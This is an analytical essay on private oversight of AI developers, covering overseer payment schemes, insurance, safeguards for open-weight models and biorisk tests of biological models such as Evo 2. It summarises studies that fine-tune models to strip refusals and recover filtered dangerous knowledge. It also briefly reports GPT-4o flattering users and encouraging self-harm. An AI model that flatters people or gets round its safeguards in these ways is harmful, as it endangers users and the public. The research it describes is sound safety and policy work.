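If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, companies as a group do better by developing safely once the risk of disaster exceeds one third. Without oversight, competition leads them to do so only when the risk exceeds about 78%. An overseer could do the most good between these two thresholds, a range Bova and colleagues call the "dilemma zone".

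They compared two ways of paying overseers. A bounty rewards an overseer for each unsafe company it catches. Under "Vigilant Incentives", the government pays for every company overseen, but takes the money back if it discovers that the overseer missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, the overseer's profits are as follows.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: overseer invests | Bounty: does not invest | Vigilant: overseer invests | Vigilant: does not invest |
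|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the overseer invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties for catching violations fail because a good overseer deters companies from committing them, which leaves it with none to catch. It has paid for its tests and earns nothing, so it stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Raising the bounty does not help, because an overseer that deters violations still has none to collect it on.

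Vigilant Incentives make good testing profitable when companies adjust to the quality of oversight. The payment must exceed

cost of investing / (1 − p²)

where p is the detection rate of an overseer that does not invest. If that rate is zero, the payment only has to exceed the cost of investing. The scheme does not reward good testing when companies are always safe, because a lazy overseer then keeps its payment too. In the simulations, some overseers did become complacent, and some unsafe behaviour returned.

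Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that had the same detection rate. Unlike the private overseers, the regulator eliminated unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. But it also kept slowing companies down when the risk was low enough to be worth taking. The private overseers largely stopped investing in those cases, so the market had the advantage of avoiding overregulation. Bova and colleagues accept that overregulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough, so their comparison gives less support to private overseers for biological models than for ordinary software agents.

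Ball's revocation works somewhat like a Vigilant Incentive, because an overseer that ignores breaches loses its future fees. The penalty grows with the business the licence brings in, so an overseer with four clients has less to lose than one with forty. In the model, the cost of good testing does not depend on the number of companies in the market. A real biology laboratory might cost $2 million a year whether it served twenty clients or four. The payment per client would have to exceed $100,000 with twenty clients and $500,000 with four.

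The government also needs a way to find what an overseer missed. This should be easiest with open-weight models, since a public laboratory can download the model and repeat the overseer's tests. With a closed model, the laboratory would first need access from the developer.

### What the model leaves out

The model assigns each company to an overseer, so no company can choose a lenient one, and the race to the bottom cannot occur. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), acknowledges that it does not model what determines competition between overseers. Reducing the number of overseers from 50 to 10 did not change the results. Bova expects that it would if the overseers competed, and that fewer of them would then invest in good testing.

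Reducing the number of AI companies to 10 made their behaviour more erratic, and fewer overseers invested in the dilemma zone, where good testing was needed. Vigilant Incentives still reduced risk, but less reliably. The same could happen in niches, since a new segment might have fewer than ten firms.

The journal version also tested a mixture of the two payment schemes. The market survived when bounties made up 10% of the payments but collapsed when they made up 20%. A government could get such a mixture by accident, for instance if overseers won future contracts by building a reputation for catching violations.

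The model also leaves out market segments, because all the companies compete in one market. Bova notes that large AI companies operate in several markets, that at least one is likely to end up with too little regulation, and that governments may not know which. The proposed next step is a model of linked markets, which could in principle test Ball's niches directly.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a related question, using a model in which several competing firms build on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit. If this is right, a separate overseer for agent startups could be watching the firms with better incentives to invest in safety, while the larger shortfall is at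 their supplier.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between developers and users who decide how often to check an AI system, but does not include regulators whose behaviour changes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists which institutions would align companies' goals with safety as an open research question. None of these three works models overseers that compete for clients across several segments.

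### Who chooses the overseer

In an essay first published by AI Frontiers, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, objects that under current proposals developers would typically both select and pay the organisations that certify them. This gives an overseer a financial reason to lower its standards. Field studies of paid auditors in other industries can show how strong this incentive is in practice.

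However, companies can pay for oversight without choosing their overseer. Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay into a common fund and have an independent administrator choose who examines them. Overseers would submit plans for each job, and a committee would compare prices only among the plans that met the technical requirements. A company could object to an overseer because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a friendlier one. They would also forbid paying an overseer for a favourable result or paying it more for finding more failures. The second ban is consistent with Bova's result on bounties.

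Under this plan, overseers could still compete on quality and cost, but leniency would no longer win them clients. The plan might also help small segments, because the fund would charge fees on a sliding scale and make grants for shared methods and new overseers. The largest developers could then help pay for tests that a small segment could not afford. One drawback is that companies could not opt out of paying, which Ball's scheme allows. Another is that the whole system's independence would depend on the committee that assigned the work.

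Ball's own safeguards mostly concern staff. He suggests requiring an overseer's employees to sell their investments in AI developers, keeping people with recent industry experience off its board, and limiting their share of its staff. These measures would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the overseer would still depend on its clients' fees. Ball also expects reputation to help, because AI developers want to sell to large companies in regulated industries and would therefore value a respected certificate. That seems plausible for an agent sold to banks, but less convincing for an open-weight model that people download for free.

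Hadfield relies instead on the government's safety targets, which a lenient overseer should eventually miss. This works best when accidents are frequent enough to count. A robot overseer whose clients had thousands of machines in warehouses might have a useful injury record within a year. An accident record is of little use for judging how well an overseer prevents rare disasters. If an overseer's four clients each have a 2% yearly chance of a disaster, there is a 45% chance that none happens in ten years. If a better overseer halves each client's risk to 1%, that chance rises only to 67%. The licensing authority would therefore have to judge an overseer of biological models by the quality of its tests, as Hadfield and Clark propose for red-teaming companies.

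### Insurers as overseers

The alternative from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is compulsory liability insurance. A separate LawAI blog post explains why insurers sometimes act as private regulators. Safer clients allow an insurer to offer lower premiums and win customers, and preventing accidents among policyholders saves the insurer money. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and install devices that record how customers drive. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a variant in which regulators would require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn regular payments but can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs.

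Insurance can also make firms less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than this moral hazard causes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, although he states that it did not fund the research.

In his account, the potential is greatest where firms would otherwise take too little care. Firms often do so because they cannot lose more than they own, which leaves them little financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. An insurer with more capital would bear part of that loss and could charge for the risk in advance. Whether it would also inspect its clients depends on the policy and the market. People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million receive a disproportionate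 share of insurers' attention.

Trout reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about competition from Ball. An insurer that pays for safety research or teaches a client to avoid accidents may lose that client to a rival that charges lower premiums and benefits from the improvement without having paid for it. An insurer with no competitors keeps more of the benefit, and Trout cites studies in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some of the insurance that nuclear power stations must have by law. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

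He also favours mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders. Members pay for one another's accidents, so they have reason to share information and to pressure careless members. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

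For frontier AI, Trout recommends one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He does not expect the market to create it unaided, so legislators would have to require the insurance and prohibit pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself.

This is an argument for an insurer that specialises in the largest developers and the worst losses, whether the product is a closed or an open-weight model, rather than in one of Ball's segments. The argument is weaker for robots, because Trout finds much less scope for insurers to improve safety when a product injures its buyer. In those cases, customers and ordinary liability already give the manufacturer reasons to be careful.

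Like collective revocation, a mutual makes firms suffer for each other's failures, but the money they pay goes to the victims. A proposal on Lawfare would similarly make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them caused but could not pay for. Neither arrangement suits a niche with few members. If five biology laboratories shared a $500 million loss equally, each would owe $100 million, which could bankrupt most nonprofits.

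Insurers also need to know what they are insuring, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they cannot see which models their clients use or whether the claimed safety controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could price the risk but could not make clients reduce it. In *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a formal model of insurance and certification, more insurance capacity does not help the market distinguish competent providers from incompetent ones when insurers do not monitor. Compulsory insurance would therefore still need specialist testers.

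Trout also concedes that when one company improves its security against deliberate misuse, attackers may move to another, and that insurers have struggled to coordinate protection across their clients. Ball's safe harbour covers such misuse, which makes it hard to combine with Trout's scheme. If victims cannot sue a developer over its customers' misuse, the developer has little reason to insure against it. Legislators who wanted insurers to police misuse would therefore have to cap the safe harbour or withhold it.

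## Experiments on safeguards in open-weight models

An overseer or insurer can only require precautions that a developer can take, and publishing a model's weights permanently rules out several. Experiments since 2025 show fairly clearly which precautions remain possible, but less clearly how well they work.

### What still works after release

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) looked through the usual stages of AI risk management for measures that fail once the developer loses control of the model. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the findings. The table shows whether seven common oversight tools still work after the developer loses control.

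| Tool | What happens to it after release | Needs continuing control by the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Findings stay useful if testers allowed for later changes to the model | No |
| Filtering of training data | The gap in the model's knowledge remains until someone trains it further | No |
| Monitoring of use | Covers only copies that run on a monitored service | Yes |
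| Account bans | A banned user can run a downloaded copy | Yes |
| Patches | Reach only users who choose to install them | Yes, to reach every user |
| Recall | Can stop some new downloads, but leaves existing copies in use | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Anyone can report harm, but the developer has no usage records to check | Partly |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show why open-weight models are hard to recall. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI published a corrected version,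 users could keep running the old one.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also lists classifiers among the lost safeguards. Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A developer can publish one alongside the weights, which Tse and colleagues think helps against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but users can switch it off.

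Hosting sites keep some control because they could check who downloads a model or monitor how people use the copies the sites run. Tse and colleagues see these sites and the companies that deploy open models as the main remaining points of control. However, a developer's restrictions on use often disappear when someone modifies the model and uploads the result. Ball's scheme certifies developers and has no obvious place for hosting sites.

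His timetable of yearly audits is also a problem, since an audit in December cannot undo a release in June. Revoking the safe harbour would not take the model out of circulation either. An overseer of open-weight models therefore has to do most of its work before each release, while the developer can still change or withhold the model.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers usually add safeguards after a model's main training. They train it to refuse harmful requests, or try to suppress dangerous knowledge it has already acquired. Both kinds can be removed, and Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards.

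Some current open-weight models need little modification before they will help with harmful tasks. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its cybersecurity tests of recent open-weight models. British and American government testers found the same with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, it helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing. An overseer would learn little about the risk of an open-weight model by checking only whether it refuses harmful requests.

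O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. They trained one model on the full data and removed biology-related documents that could have harmful uses from the data for the others. The stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A more selective version, which passed suspicious documents to a second classifier, took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

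The researchers measured the effect of filtering with biology questions that are fairly harmless themselves but stand in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less of this material than the unfiltered model and did about as well on other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid the safeguards added after training, but not the effects of filtering. Ordinary customers may therefore weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own work.

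The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination of defences held up when someone both trained the model further and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They think finding good training data may be the greater obstacle for an attacker, since the harmless substitute data in their experiment and the accompanying tests cost their creators more than $200,000 to produce. A cost like that is a real obstacle for an amateur but probably a small one for a government.

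Results from 2026 partly support the case for filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and compared removing individual tokens from the training data with removing whole documents. When tokens were removed, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as models grew, but the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models.

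*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports less encouraging results for filtering alone. It also used medicine as the test subject, with models of up to about one billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model needed to train on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. When Glarou and Jaggi also suppressed medical knowledge repeatedly during the main training, the number rose to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. That is still only about 0.01% of what the model saw in its main training.

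The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why these figures seem to conflict with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi recorded when a model could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether one could answer questions. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of a subject well before it learns the facts. Neither experiment shows which measure better indicates real danger, so an overseer would have to decide.

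Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They dispute that the missing training data explains the models' resistance to tampering, though they base this on only a few runs with a limited budget. An overseer should therefore not treat a record of what a developer filtered as proof of safety, and would still need to test the finished model against an attack.

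Filtering also seems to suit some dangers better than others. Casper and colleagues find the best evidence for it where developers remove a whole area of science or engineering. It works less well against general tendencies such as toxic language, and it may be difficult to use in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes whether the results carry over to biological foundation models as an open question.

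Partially filtering training data may achieve very little. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

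### Testing the worst case before release

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI mainly wanted to know how dangerous malicious users could make gpt-oss. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to what the model could do after a determined attacker modified it.

Before the release in August 2025, they therefore attacked the model themselves, acting as a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while maintaining its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's best internal methods.

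The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On that one, it was one point ahead. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. In outside tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model.

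OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that, in deciding on release, the company considered whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

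This is the most thorough of the published tests of its kind discussed here, but Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same additional training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. A better attack might also have drawn more capability out of gpt-oss. Apart from SecureBio's contribution, OpenAI ran the tests itself, judged them against its own threshold and decided whether to publish its own model. A private overseer could improve on that arrangement even if it used the same tests.

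Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such testing "currently uncommon in practice". Thinking Machines, an American AI developer that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, has done it. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions trained to comply with harmful requests remained comparable to existing open models on tests of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

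The Inkling study confirms that companies other than OpenAI can test modified versions of a model before publication. However, its test appears to have been milder, since Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals but not the further training that Wallace and colleagues used to raise dangerous capabilities.

Z.AI took a different precaution and released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tried the model first, then Z.AI offered broader access through its own service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives defenders some time with a model while its developer can still restrict access, but the model can still do harm afterwards. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the research organisation's findings, reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox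 browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### How much risk a release adds

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed comparing open models with closed models and with older technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps:

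1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the existing risk without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of added risk weak for several kinds of misuse. They expected this to change as models and defences developed. Assessing added risk is still useful because it stops critics from blaming an open model for information that anyone could find with a search engine.

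On its own, though, the test allows risk to build up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose an overseer approves any open model that scores no more than four points above its best predecessor on a test of dangerous biology. After five such releases, open models could score 20 points higher, even though each release met the rule. A fixed limit on acceptable risk, used alongside the comparison, would prevent this. OpenAI's first question provided such a limit, whereas Thinking Machines says its decision was primarily about what Inkling would add to existing open models.

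The other change since 2024 is in the closed models used for comparison. Open models now follow the leading closed ones by months, though estimates differ:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), using data from 2025, put the lag at about one year.
- Epoch AI estimated about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months.
- On cybersecurity alone, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity in October 2026 was six to seven months.

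These measurements use different tests and models, so they do not show a steady trend. AISI's figures suggest the gap narrowed, while Epoch AI's general figures do not. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, though it beat earlier open models.

An open model that catches up with a closed one offers the same capabilities without monitoring or bans. If those capabilities are dangerous, the marginal risk of releasing the open model may be large, even if the lag is short and people can already get similar capabilities from the closed model.

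This mattered less in 2024 because closed models were weaker. By April 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems. It also warns that its measurements do not predict how soon open models will match the latest jump in closed models' capabilities.

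Tse and colleagues conclude that open models should face lower capability thresholds than closed ones, and that evaluators should judge them by what a well-resourced attacker could make them do. They would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and use simpler checks for those well behind. They would also take society's defences into account, so the same model might be acceptable one year and unacceptable another. That seems sensible, but it gives whoever sets the threshold a great deal of discretion.

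### Could a general overseer do this?

The experiments strengthen the case for testing open-weight models differently. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues for choosing the less burdensome of two equally effective evaluations. For open-weight models, tests that leave the safeguards in place are less burdensome than tests that remove them, but they are also less effective.

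In some ways, a general overseer would be better placed than a specialist to run both kinds of test. AISI gives open and closed models the same 70 short cybersecurity tasks, which lets it measure the lag between them. An overseer that dealt only with open models would have to get closed-model results from someone else. The skills also overlap. O'Brien and colleagues point out that attacks on a model's weights can help evaluators of closed models too, because a model that withstands many such attacks probably lacks the dangerous capability altogether.

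Tse and colleagues' framework is a companion to a general framework for frontier AI. It keeps the same six stages but changes the measures that depend on the developer's control. Tse and colleagues left out the risk of AI systems escaping human control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The general framework may be enough for that risk.

The main objection is that a common standard could amount to a ban on open release. If a certificate required a developer to monitor users, ban accounts and withdraw faulty models, no open-weight developer could earn one. A standard based on results could have much the same effect. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. A rule that safeguards must withstand every attack would therefore exclude any open model that depended on them. A general overseer might accept this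 if most of its fees came from closed developers, who compete with open ones.

This is a strong argument against identical rules, but different rules do not require a second oversight body. A general overseer could ask every developer how much harm people could do with the product in the form they receive it. The developer of a closed model could cite its monitoring and bans, while the developer of an open model would have to show that the model was not too dangerous even without safeguards. Legislators could also exempt developers of open models from duties they cannot perform.

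Tse and colleagues accept that some open models would still fail, and they would suspend the release of a model whose risk was unacceptable, even though Z.AI's business depends on open release. The ban would be based on what people could do with the model, and a specialised overseer that took the same evidence seriously would have to reach the same decision.

A specialised overseer might still accept more risk because it would be familiar with the benefits of open weights. They let outside researchers inspect a model and let hospitals use it without sending patient data to another company. The overseer might also accept too much risk, since all the developers it oversaw would want to publish their models. None of these experiments tested how an overseer would weigh these benefits against the risks.

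## Experiments and audits on biological foundation models

Evo 2 and many other biological models have open weights, so their developers cannot recall them after release, just as OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss. They differ from chatbots in most other ways, and these differences affect which precautions are possible and who can check them.

### How they differ from chatbots

Evo 2 writes DNA sequences and predicts the effects of changing them. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the units of the genetic code, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). An expert who reads a chatbot's answer can usually tell whether it would help someone do harm, but nobody can tell whether a DNA sequence is dangerous by reading it. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that safety frameworks built around content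 filters and refusals do not fit biological models.

The developers are different too. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models released since September 2024, including a few general chatbots. Universities produced most of them, though companies are more prominent among the best-known models. Epoch AI has little information about models that drug companies keep private.

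Many of these models are cheap to build. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3. A computing threshold designed for chatbots would miss nearly all these developers, as would Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold. The United States did once set a lower computing threshold for biological models. Cost also affects whether a developer would buy a certificate, because a year of private oversight, at the illustrative fee of $500,000 used earlier, could cost ten times as much as training the model.

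Users of biological models have mostly been specialists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, explains in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own scripts and interpret technical output.

Harm also requires laboratory work. ScienceBlog reported that when researchers tested AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of the designs, or about 5.6%, worked. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, making long DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive. The need for this work gives other people a chance to stop a dangerous DNA sequence from being used, whereas a program that an AI model writes for a cyberattack may be ready to use.

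### How many developers take precautions

Epoch AI has twice counted how many biological models have safeguards, such as filtered training data or limits on who can use the model. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had any. In a larger count in 2026, 3.2% did.

The 3.2% figure overstates how common safeguards are outside general chatbots, which account for over half of the models that have them. Of the frontier chatbots in the database, 95% had at least one safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the other models, or roughly 17 models. Epoch AI also found that only 2.5% of all models had a documented risk assessment before release.

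Epoch AI's count shows that safeguards are rare, but not how many dangerous models lack them. A model that designs harmless industrial enzymes, for example, may not need any. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the data and checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard, so it probably missed some safeguards but recorded few that don't exist. It did not assess whether the safeguards worked.

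A 2025 index from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, comes closer to answering that second question. The two organisations found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and sorted them into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. They then scored 57 of the most advanced on their misusable capabilities, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as "Red", meaning of high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they needed a closer look. More than 60% of the tools in the top category were open source, according to Zakaria.

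The 57 tools were not a random sample, so the index does not show that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. It also seems mainly to rank tools for testing, since Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools as a next step. Still, it suggests an overseer could concentrate on a few dozen models and leave most of the field alone.

The list would need frequent revision, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building an observatory that will continuously search for new tools and assess them. It will include a calculator for developers to estimate their own model's risk, though RAND says this will not work as a safety certificate. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the field still lacks basic measurements of what these models can do.

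### Did leaving viruses out of Evo 2 work?

Evo 2's developers are among the few who took a precaution and reported testing it. They excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, from its training data to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. ScienceBlog reported that in the developers' own tests, the model did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses.

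Those checks covered the model as released. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, asked whether the gap would remain after deliberate tampering. Their framework, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence (the severity of the disease a virus causes).

Further training restored some of the missing ability with very little compute. The model improved quickly on viruses closely related to those in the new training data, even ones it had not seen, but much less on more distant relatives. Its prediction score improved by about 20% in one virus family and did not change significantly in another.

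In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) separately tested whether a version of Evo 2 with further training could recognise mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, although that virus was not in its training data. The table shows the main results of both projects.

| Test | Evo 2 as released | After further training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
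| Effects of mutations in human viruses (Wei and colleagues; 0 is no relation, 1 is perfect) | 0.034 | 0.164 | Similar to a protein model trained without the exclusion |
| Virulence of influenza in mice (Wei and colleagues; same scale) | 0.46 | About 5% better | About 0.26 for a general language model |
| Mutations that evade immunity (Black and colleagues; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | About 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8 for a public tool built for the task |

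The virulence result is the most awkward for the developers because the released model already contained the information. Wei and colleagues extracted it from the model's internal activity without further training. However, 0.46 was the best of many readings from different parts of the model, so it may be somewhat too high. The test also covered only one type of virus.

The exclusion therefore did less than the developers' own checks might have suggested. But the recovered abilities were weak. A correlation of 0.164 is far too low to pick out individual mutations reliably, and Wei and colleagues say their findings do not show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat. In the COVID-19 test, the specialised tool, which was already public, gave better predictions, so tampering with Evo 2 added little marginal risk.

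These results look worse for filtering than those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered language models resisted 10,000 steps of further training. One possible reason is that related organisms share much of their genetics, so a model can learn about an excluded virus from the sequences that remain. The tests also measured different abilities. An overseer should not assume that a precaution will work as well for a biological model as it does for a chatbot.

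Tampering is also getting easier. In 2026, Righetti and colleagues reported that an AI engineer with no background in biology had largely reproduced Black and colleagues' sequence-prediction result using a general coding agent. They thought the immediate risk was low because better tools were already public, but warned that the same kind of safeguard would fail on a more capable model.

An overseer would need to attack an open-weight biological model before release, as with other open-weight models, but designing the tests takes specialist knowledge. Even a good average score may mislead, because, as Black and colleagues point out, a model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces something viable and new could be more worrying than one that is more accurate within familiar limits. They call for "rule-out" tests, which would give enough confidence that a particular danger is absent,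 and prefer tests that work across many models.

### What a trial with novices can show

The best-known experiment on AI and biological risk tested general language models rather than specialised biological ones. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet and the best language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the rest to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

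Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

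Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The result is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but poor evidence that they made no difference.

It says even less about biological foundation models, for several reasons:

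- The participants worked from a known sequence. The main worry about specialised models is that they could help someone design a new one.
- The participants were beginners, whereas these models have so far been most useful to experts, who already have the laboratory skills that the participants lacked.
- The trial compared people with and without general language models. Hong and colleagues themselves note that newer biology-specific systems, and language models connected to other tools, fall outside its results.

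Researchers often distinguish between raising the floor, which means helping beginners do what experts already can, and raising the ceiling, which means helping experts do something new. Hong and colleagues measured the first effect, so their result does not justify leaving specialised models without oversight, because the concern with those models is the second.

The trial shows that laboratory work was still a serious obstacle for beginners in 2025. Computer-based work is less of an obstacle. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that general AI agents consistently matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical procedures. Results were mixed on tasks that needed creativity, and the agents could not automate the whole process.

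### Data, access and DNA orders

A biological model causes harm only through a chain of steps, so an overseer can intervene at three main points and does not have to rely on controlling the model.

| | Training data | Access to the model | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has control | Laboratories and databases that hold the data | The developer, until it publishes the weights | Companies that make DNA to order |
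| Does it help with models that are already public? | Only by withholding new data | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | Much of the data is already public | Few developers restrict access | Checks miss some sequences and some customers |

Training data may be the scarcest input to biological models. Righetti and colleagues point out that the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of protein structures used to train AlphaFold 2, represents decades of research worth about $12 billion. That is 12,000 times what they estimate it cost to train the model. If dangerous abilities depend on data of similar quality, restricting a few new datasets could achieve more than inspecting hundreds of models. Righetti and colleagues favour a proposal to require identity checks and approval for access to the most worrying new data on viruses.

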